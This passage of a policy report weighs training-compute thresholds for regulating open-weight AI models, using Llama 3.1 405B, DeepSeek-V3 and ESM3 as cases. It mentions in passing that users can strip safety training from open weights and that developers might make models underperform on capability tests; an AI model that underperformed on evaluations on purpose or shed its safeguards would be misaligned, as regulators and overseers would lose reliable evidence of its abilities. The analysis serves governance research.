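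So few participants completed the whole workflow that the trial can't rule out an important effect. The confidence interval for the completion rate runs from about a quarter of the control group's rate to more than two and a half times it. The result also dates from mid-2025, and AI models have improved greatly since then. The trial does show that a model can do well on biology tests without making novices much better in a laboratory. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the models often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong.

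Risk therefore doesn't rise steadily with capability. If an attacker is stuck on laboratory technique, a model that is better at theory may make no difference until it can also help with the technique. Risk also depends on things that training compute doesn't measure. Heim and Koessler list several, including how many people want to cause harm and how well society can defend itself.

The common objection that compute thresholds ignore safety training loses some force for open models. Hooker points out that two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in risk if only one has had safety training, which is a real problem when the models are closed. But users can cheaply remove safety training from open weights, so for the worst kinds of misuse a regulator should probably assume that it's gone.

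### Whether a developer can know enough before release

Meta fixed the 405B's compute budget before training, so it knew the approximate total long before release. Outsiders can count the parameters in the published weights, but they can't tell from the weights how many tokens Meta trained on, so they have to trust Meta for that part of the figure. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU and US thresholds both relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical means of verifying them. Cloud companies' billing records could be used to check their customers' figures, but not those of a company like Meta that trains on its own clusters.

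The compute used to train an open model before release doesn't limit what the model can do later, because other people can improve it by training it further, connecting it to tools or letting it work longer on each question.

Further training can be surprisingly effective, as Nvidia showed when its cut-down version of the 405B outperformed the original in mathematics. Heim and Koessler cite research suggesting that improvements after pre-training can help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. For Llama 3.1 70B, that would be equivalent to a total of between 3×10^25 FLOP, slightly below the 405B's total, and 1.3×10^26 FLOP, above the US threshold. This estimate is rough because the gains vary by task and Meta's post-training had already achieved some of them.

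Tools add capability with little or no training. Hooker gives the example of retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and puts them into the model's input. Retrieval is especially useful for tasks that depend on specialised or recent information, and she mentions biology and cybersecurity among them. The 405B's longer context has a similar effect, since a user can supply whole books or datasets that were not in its training data.

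Letting a model work longer uses more inference compute, the computation a model performs when people use it. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that neither the EU threshold nor the revoked US one covers inference compute. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that a capability that normally needs 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model made repeated attempts and reasoned for longer. The paper doesn't measure this, so the hundredfold figure isn't strong evidence, but simple arithmetic shows why the effect could be large.

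Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 5% of the time, and its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%.

If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, 50 attempts by the 405B use about 4×10^17 FLOP, or roughly a hundred-millionth of its training compute. In practice the gain would be smaller, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The user also needs a way to recognise the successful attempt. This is often easy in hacking, where an exploit either works or doesn't, but hard in biology, where checking may take weeks in a laboratory. Extra inference compute is therefore likely to increase cyber risk sooner than biological risk.

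A developer can test for some of this before release. Heim and Koessler recommend that evaluators fine-tune and otherwise enhance a model to see what it can do, and Meta gave the teams in its weapons-planning tests search, documents and code tools. But evaluators can only use the methods that exist at the time. Meta released the 405B seven weeks before OpenAI introduced o1, the model that popularised training for long reasoning. Nvidia later applied that kind of training to its model derived from the 405B, so Meta's tests from before July 2024 couldn't have covered its effects.

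New methods also improve closed models, and they may leave the ranking of models by compute largely unchanged. But if a new method makes Llama 3.1 405B dangerous, Meta can't restrict the existing copies.

Regulating inference directly would not solve this for open models. Ansari reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models, and finds that commercial providers already use the technology behind 15 of them in production. Those ratings apply to models that companies run as a service. The methods are less useful when people run models on their own machines, and fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into the model itself. Ansari would keep training-compute thresholds as an initial screen, with other rules for what happens after training.

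### Models on the wrong side of the line

A training-compute threshold can cover a model that turns out to be fairly harmless or leave out one that needed attention.

The 405B is arguably a false positive. Within about a week of its release, the Strange Loop Canon post *LLMs breach a threshold* noted that the model had far exceeded the EU threshold and asked what had changed, citing Meta's finding of no significant uplift. It objected that lawmakers had set their limits slightly above existing models without evidence of danger at that level. It also quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thought 10^26 made no sense as a cutoff for extremely risky models but was a fairly good way to identify models beyond the current cutting edge.

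Under Toner's distinction, the objection only partly succeeds. The uplift studies are the kind of examination that a filter is supposed to trigger, so their reassuring results show that exceeding 10^25 FLOP was a poor reason to assume the model was dangerous, but not that it was wrong to look. How much that mistake matters depends on the obligations that follow. A few months of testing is a small burden for a company like Meta, but the EU's duties continue throughout the model's life unless the Commission accepts that the model is an exception.

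DeepSeek-V3 is the clearest false negative among general-purpose models. It matched or beat the 405B on most tests, so if the 405B's capabilities justified a closer look in July 2024, DeepSeek-V3's did too in December. The EU presumption didn't apply to DeepSeek-V3, so in practice a closer look would have depended on the Commission using its power to designate models below the compute threshold.

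Specialised models may need far less compute than general-purpose ones to be dangerous in their own field. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, its shape or a description of its function, and the model fills in the rest. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download. The larger ones, with 7 and 98 billion, are available only through an online service with safety filters.

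Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. They therefore argue that the EU's rules for systemic-risk models should apply to ESM3, although they put its training compute at 1.07×10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the EU threshold.

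They attribute that figure to the smallest version, probably by mistake. With 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, the short formula gives about 6.5×10^21 FLOP. The larger figure fits the 98-billion-parameter version, if it was trained on the data a little over twice. If so, compute looks even less useful for predicting risk here, because the version that anyone can download would be about 1,500 times below the EU threshold.

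The evidence that ESM3 is dangerous is much weaker than the evidence about its compute. The researchers used their own judgement to rate the seven steps, based on the model's documentation, and nobody has tested the ratings. An attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and considerable skill. The paper also cites other researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk.

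A lower threshold wouldn't bring ESM3 under the Act. Only general-purpose models can be classed as posing systemic risk, and ESM3 probably isn't general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines because it doesn't generate human language. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act doesn't currently regulate ESM3 in any meaningful way, even though the Act's criteria for designating models mention biological sequences. They suggest that the Commission revise its guidelines to recognise models with a wide range of abilities within one field, or that legislators allow designation of models that aren't general-purpose.

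The American order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data, but Hooker found problems with it too. One protein model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it about sixfold without appearing clearly riskier than earlier models. A developer could also avoid this threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set. The free version of ESM3 would have fallen below it even without doing so.

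### What remains of the argument for open models

The link between training compute and capability has the strongest support. Among models of similar design and age, the one trained with more compute is usually more capable, so compute is a reasonable way to identify the models likely to be most capable. It is a poor way to compare models from different years or with very different designs. Open models make compute an even less reliable guide, because anyone can train a smaller model on a large open model's outputs, which can make the smaller one more capable than its own training compute suggests.

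The link between capability and risk is still a reason to test models. Nobody has shown that the 405B gave attackers significant help, and the best trial of newer models found a modest benefit at most. But those studies covered particular models, users and tools at one point in time, so they can't establish how much help a stronger open model would give.

A developer can still know a model's training compute before release, which is especially useful for an open model because that is the last chance to withhold it. But training compute doesn't set an upper limit on what others will later get the model to do. Tests therefore need to include fine-tuning and tools, and leave some margin for methods that don't exist yet.

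The weakest of the four ideas is that a fixed amount of training compute separates the models that matter from the rest. A developer about to publish the weights of a model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP has a strong reason to test it first. As DeepSeek-V3 showed, there may be an equally strong reason to test a model trained with 3×10^24 FLOP, but its developer has to look at the model's capabilities to find out.

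## Where the line should sit for open models

Llama 3.1 405B falls between the two thresholds because EU legislators set theirs just below the training compute of the largest models of 2023, while the Biden administration set its own well above it. Neither set a separate threshold for models with public weights. Dozens of models have since passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but most of the leading open ones seem to have stayed under it. Some critics want to change the thresholds, while others want to treat open models differently or stop relying on compute. Only the strictest proposals would have kept Meta from publishing the weights.

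### Why the numbers differ tenfold

Neither the EU nor the US published a calculation behind its threshold, as the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note in *Beyond FLOPs*. They quote the Commission's explanation that the capabilities of models above 10^25 FLOPs are "not yet well enough understood", which gives a reason for having a threshold but doesn't explain why it is set at that number. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the American figure arbitrary.

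The models of the time may explain where the EU and US set their lines. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI puts it at about 2.1×10^25. By December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, Google had announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at about 5×10^25, and Inflection AI had reported 10^25 for Inflection-2. The EU line therefore covered a handful of existing models, while the US line covered no known models.

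*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), drawing on Heim and Koessler, describes 10^25 as a line at the frontier, where models may already be dangerous, and 10^26 as a line above it, where new abilities are hard to predict. A line below the frontier, at 10^24, would be the most cautious choice but might burden developers unnecessarily. The EU's choice of 10^25 and the US's choice of 10^26 fit these descriptions, since the EU was writing duties for models already in use and the US wanted notice of the next generation. The drafters of the two rules haven't confirmed this reading, so it remains an inference.

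A tenfold gap is also smaller than it sounds. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate a tenfold increase takes

log 10 ÷ log 5 ≈ 1.4 years,

or about 17 months.

The US government has also used the lower threshold. Since January 2025, a Treasury rule has barred certain US investments in Chinese companies whose AI systems took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn. The rule doesn't affect Meta's models, but it suggests that the gap between the EU and US thresholds reflects the purpose of each rule more than any disagreement between Brussels and Washington.

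In early 2024, Clark put the cost of a training run at about $10 million at the EU line and $100 million at the US line. Clark thought that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single run but that many had spent more than $10 million, and guessed that the French company Mistral was one of them. The EU would therefore end up regulating far more companies than it expected. Epoch AI later estimated that Mistral Large used 1.1×10^25 FLOP, barely over the EU line, although it based that estimate on the model's reported cost.

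### How many models are above each line

Clark's prediction has held up. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 contains 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP. Of the 25 with numerical estimates, 23 lie between the two thresholds, as Llama 3.1 405B does. The other two are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6×10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which Epoch AI speculatively put at 1.5×10^26. xAI's later Grok 4 took about 5×10^26. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, developers announced about two models a month above 10^25 during 2024. At that pace, the total would be close to 70 by December 2026.

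These counts are rough. Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models, and it inferred some totals from benchmark scores because the developers had published too little. When it tested that method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In one test, it estimated 2×10^25 FLOP for the 70B Llama 3, about three times the real total, which wrongly placed the model above the EU threshold.

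At least four of the 33 models have downloadable weights: Llama 3.1 405B, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, Mistral Large 2 and xAI's Grok-2. The 405B is the largest of the four, and none used more than 10^26 operations in training. Newer open models have mostly improved without using much more training compute. The table uses compute estimates and scores from Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

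| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1×10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Closed | 3.3×10^25 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0×10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6×10^25 | 150 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | 4.9×10^24 | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2×10^24 | 146 |
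| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8×10^24 | 148 |

All three open models are below the EU threshold of 10^25, yet Kimi K2.5 scored about as well as Grok 4 with roughly a hundredth of the compute. The estimates could be wrong by a factor of three or more, and Kimi K2.5 would need only about 70% more compute to cross the threshold. Epoch AI gives no compute figures for newer open models such as Kimi K2.6, so some may have crossed it already. Still, it finds that the best open models of 2026 trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average. A threshold that excludes such models defeats much of the purpose of an open-weight rule.

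### What a fixed number does as budgets grow

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306, and 81 above 10^26, with a range of 45 to 148. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects faster growth in the number above 10^26. Its median projection is about 10 notable models by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030, with low and high scenarios for 2030 of about 60 and 500. Both forecasts extrapolate past trends, and Epoch AI counts each large training run once, however many fine-tuned versions follow.

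The forecasts are hard to check because developers have become more secretive about compute. Public estimates put only two or three models above 10^26 FLOP, far fewer than the 10 that Epoch AI expected by 2026.

More models mean more work for the regulator. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That was about one person for each model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. If the unit doesn't grow, it would have four to five models per person at the median forecast for 2028.

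Better algorithms make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP more capable each year. Estimates of this progress range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. At those rates, by the end of 2026 a developer could use 10^25 FLOP to train a model that would have taken between 6×10^25 and 1.5×10^27 FLOP at the end of 2023.

These two trends push the threshold in opposite directions. A regulator that wants to watch only the most advanced models has to keep raising it as training budgets grow, while one worried about a particular level of ability, such as helping a novice make a weapon, has to keep lowering it. The second concern matters more for open models, because a dangerous model remains just as dangerous after closed models overtake it.

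### The Commission's power to move the line

Under Article 51(3), the Commission can change the EU threshold or add benchmarks and other indicators through a delegated act. This is a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' Council objects, normally within three months. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads the article as imposing a duty, since the Commission "shall" act when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. But the article sets no deadline, which would make it difficult to sue the Commission for doing nothing.

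The Commission doesn't appear to have adopted or formally proposed such an act by December 2026. It planned to brief member states on updating the threshold in September 2025, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. An internal note then listed a review among the priorities for 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) writes in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months.

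Raising the line to 10^26 would help only for a while. Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10^25 in mid-2025, and its median forecast is for 30 above 10^26 at the start of 2027. On those figures, a tenfold increase would give the Commission about a year and a half before roughly as many models were above the new line.

If the Commission raised the compute threshold to 10^26 before August 2027, when Meta's duties for Llama 3.1 405B begin, the model would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk. Meta would then not need to argue that the model is an exception.

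*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests tying the line to what models can do, adjusting it whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched the 405B with about a twelfth of the compute, so a strict version of this rule would have cut the EU line to about 9×10^23 in December 2024. That would have covered Llama 3.1 70B and narrowly missed the 8B. The proposal's supporters want a way to pause AI development, so they may not mind covering many models, but the EU's duties would be a heavy burden for models trained with so little compute.

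Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027. Anthropic, which endorsed the law, called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" but acknowledged that the threshold might miss some powerful models.

### One line for open and closed models

The EU applies the same compute threshold and systemic-risk duties whether or not a provider publishes a model's weights. California's SB 53 also has no exception for open models. The argument for this is that publishing a model doesn't make it less capable. If publication reduced a developer's duties, a company could avoid testing a powerful model by releasing its weights, even though it can't undo the release.

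The main objection is also raised against the Article 55 duties. Providers that can't correct their mistakes after release find those duties harder to meet, so a rule that looks neutral may favour closed models.

If the EU's rules had applied in July 2024, Meta could still have released Llama 3.1 405B, but it would have had to notify the Commission and finish a risk assessment first. Meta had already run many of the relevant tests, so the most likely effect would have been a delay of weeks or months. The Commission could have objected, but it would have had little reason to, because Meta had found no significant uplift.

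### Lighter treatment for open models

Biden's order left the question of open weights to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the US Commerce Department. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, came out on 30 July 2024, a week after the 405B. The NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights at that time, but to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

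The agency focused on marginal risk, the risk that open weights add beyond what people can already do with closed models or other technology. If a search engine gives an attacker the same help, withholding a model's weights prevents little harm and greatly hinders researchers and small companies. Meta and other developers of open models make a similar case. *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter in July 2026 arguing that restrictions would concentrate AI in a few closed companies. The signatories also presented openness as a safety measure, because users can inspect and audit a model themselves.

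Open weights do make inspection easier, but being able to test a model doesn't mean that anyone will do it well. Marginal risk also depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose each new open model gives attackers 10% more help than the last. Every release looks almost harmless compared with its predecessor, yet after ten releases the help has grown 2.6-fold. A regulator could avoid this by keeping a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI models.

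Meta's uplift studies for the 405B came close to that, since they compared people using the model with people who had only the internet. They didn't compare the open model with a closed one of similar ability, where the main difference would have been how easily users can remove the safeguards.

Under the NTIA's approach, Meta would have released the 405B exactly as it did. Extending the EU's open-source exemption to systemic-risk models wouldn't have helped Meta, because the Llama licence would still have failed the Commission's open-source test.

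### Stricter treatment for open models

Other researchers draw the opposite conclusion from the fact that nobody can recall a published model. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some future models may be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and that developers should consider other ways of sharing them. On this view, a regulator should accept more false alarms for open models because it can't undo the release of a dangerous model it missed. It could set a lower compute threshold for open models, require them to pass harder tests, or both.

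A line at 10^24 for open models would have covered DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 70B and all three open models in the table above. It would have made no difference to the 405B, which was already over 10^25.

Harder tests might have delayed the release of the 405B's weights by months. Meta didn't report testing a version of the model without its trained refusals, so a strict regulator would probably have asked for that before allowing publication. In the meantime, Meta could have offered the model through its own servers. Given the later uplift results, the model would probably have passed eventually.

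A ban on publishing the weights of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would have stopped the release of Llama 3.1 405B. It would also have prevented the Hermes models and Nvidia's 253B version, which were built from those weights. But it would have delayed open models of that ability by only five months, because DeepSeek-V3 was trained with less compute than the threshold. The main difficulty with strict rules in one jurisdiction is that users can download a comparable model from a developer elsewhere. This objection is weaker when a model is far ahead of every other open model, which is also when strict rules would be most useful.

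### Tests of the developer or of capability

Some proposals would rely less on compute or drop it. The simplest would base the rules on the developer, as the state laws do with their revenue test, although that test applies only in addition to a compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) also mentions developer-focused rules as an option for the EU.

A developer's revenue is a fair guide to whether it can pay for testing, but not to what other people could do with the model's weights. A revenue test with no compute threshold would have covered Meta's whole Llama family, including the 8B, and missed a better open model from a small start-up. The 405B would have come out on time, since Meta can easily afford the testing.

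A relative compute line would cover only models near the current frontier, for example those trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. In July 2024 the largest run on Epoch AI's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The 405B used about three quarters as much compute, so it would have been covered. It would have dropped out seven months later, when xAI released Grok-3. Epoch AI expects only about 11 models a year in that top group by 2030, which a small office could manage. But developers would have to know how much compute their competitors used, and the rule would miss today's leading open models by an even wider margin than the EU line does.

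A distillation test fills one gap in a compute threshold by also covering models distilled from a covered model. New York's RAISE Act included such a test when legislators first passed it, and Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a similar bill in Arizona. With a threshold of 10^26, the test would not have covered the 405B or models distilled from it, but with a threshold of 10^25 it could have covered small models trained on the 405B's outputs, if a regulator could find out where their training data came from.

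Perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, would be a more direct measure of capability than compute. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i),

where p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and lower is better.

Perplexity is an attractive replacement for compute because it directly measures prediction error, and compute matters to regulators partly because it reduces that error. A more efficient developer therefore couldn't avoid a perplexity threshold just by using fewer operations. Anyone can also measure perplexity on open weights without the developer's help. But predicting text well is only part of what makes a model useful or dangerous, and a developer could game the measure by training on the test text. Perplexity also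 largely misses the gains from reinforcement learning, which is a serious gap for open models because other people can add such training after release, as Nvidia did with its version of the 405B. A perplexity threshold set at the mid-2024 frontier would probably have covered the 405B, so its effect on Meta's release would have depended on the duties attached to it.

Testing for particular abilities measures what regulators care about more directly than compute does. The European Commission can already designate a model on such grounds, and its advice on AI agents is that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn criticize compute thresholds, but they warn that a qualitative test with many parts would leave developers too unsure of their legal position. Another advantage of compute is that a developer knows it before training.

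With open models, though, the developer makes a second decision after training, which is whether to publish the weights. A compute line could still give the regulator early notice, and capability tests could then apply to any model whose weights a developer plans to publish, including models somewhat below the line. Those tests would have covered both the 405B and DeepSeek-V3. Meta would probably have passed and released its model a little later. Someone would still have to choose the tests, keep them up to date and make sure developers don't deliberately make their models underperform, and a body of 36 people would struggle to do that for every open model.
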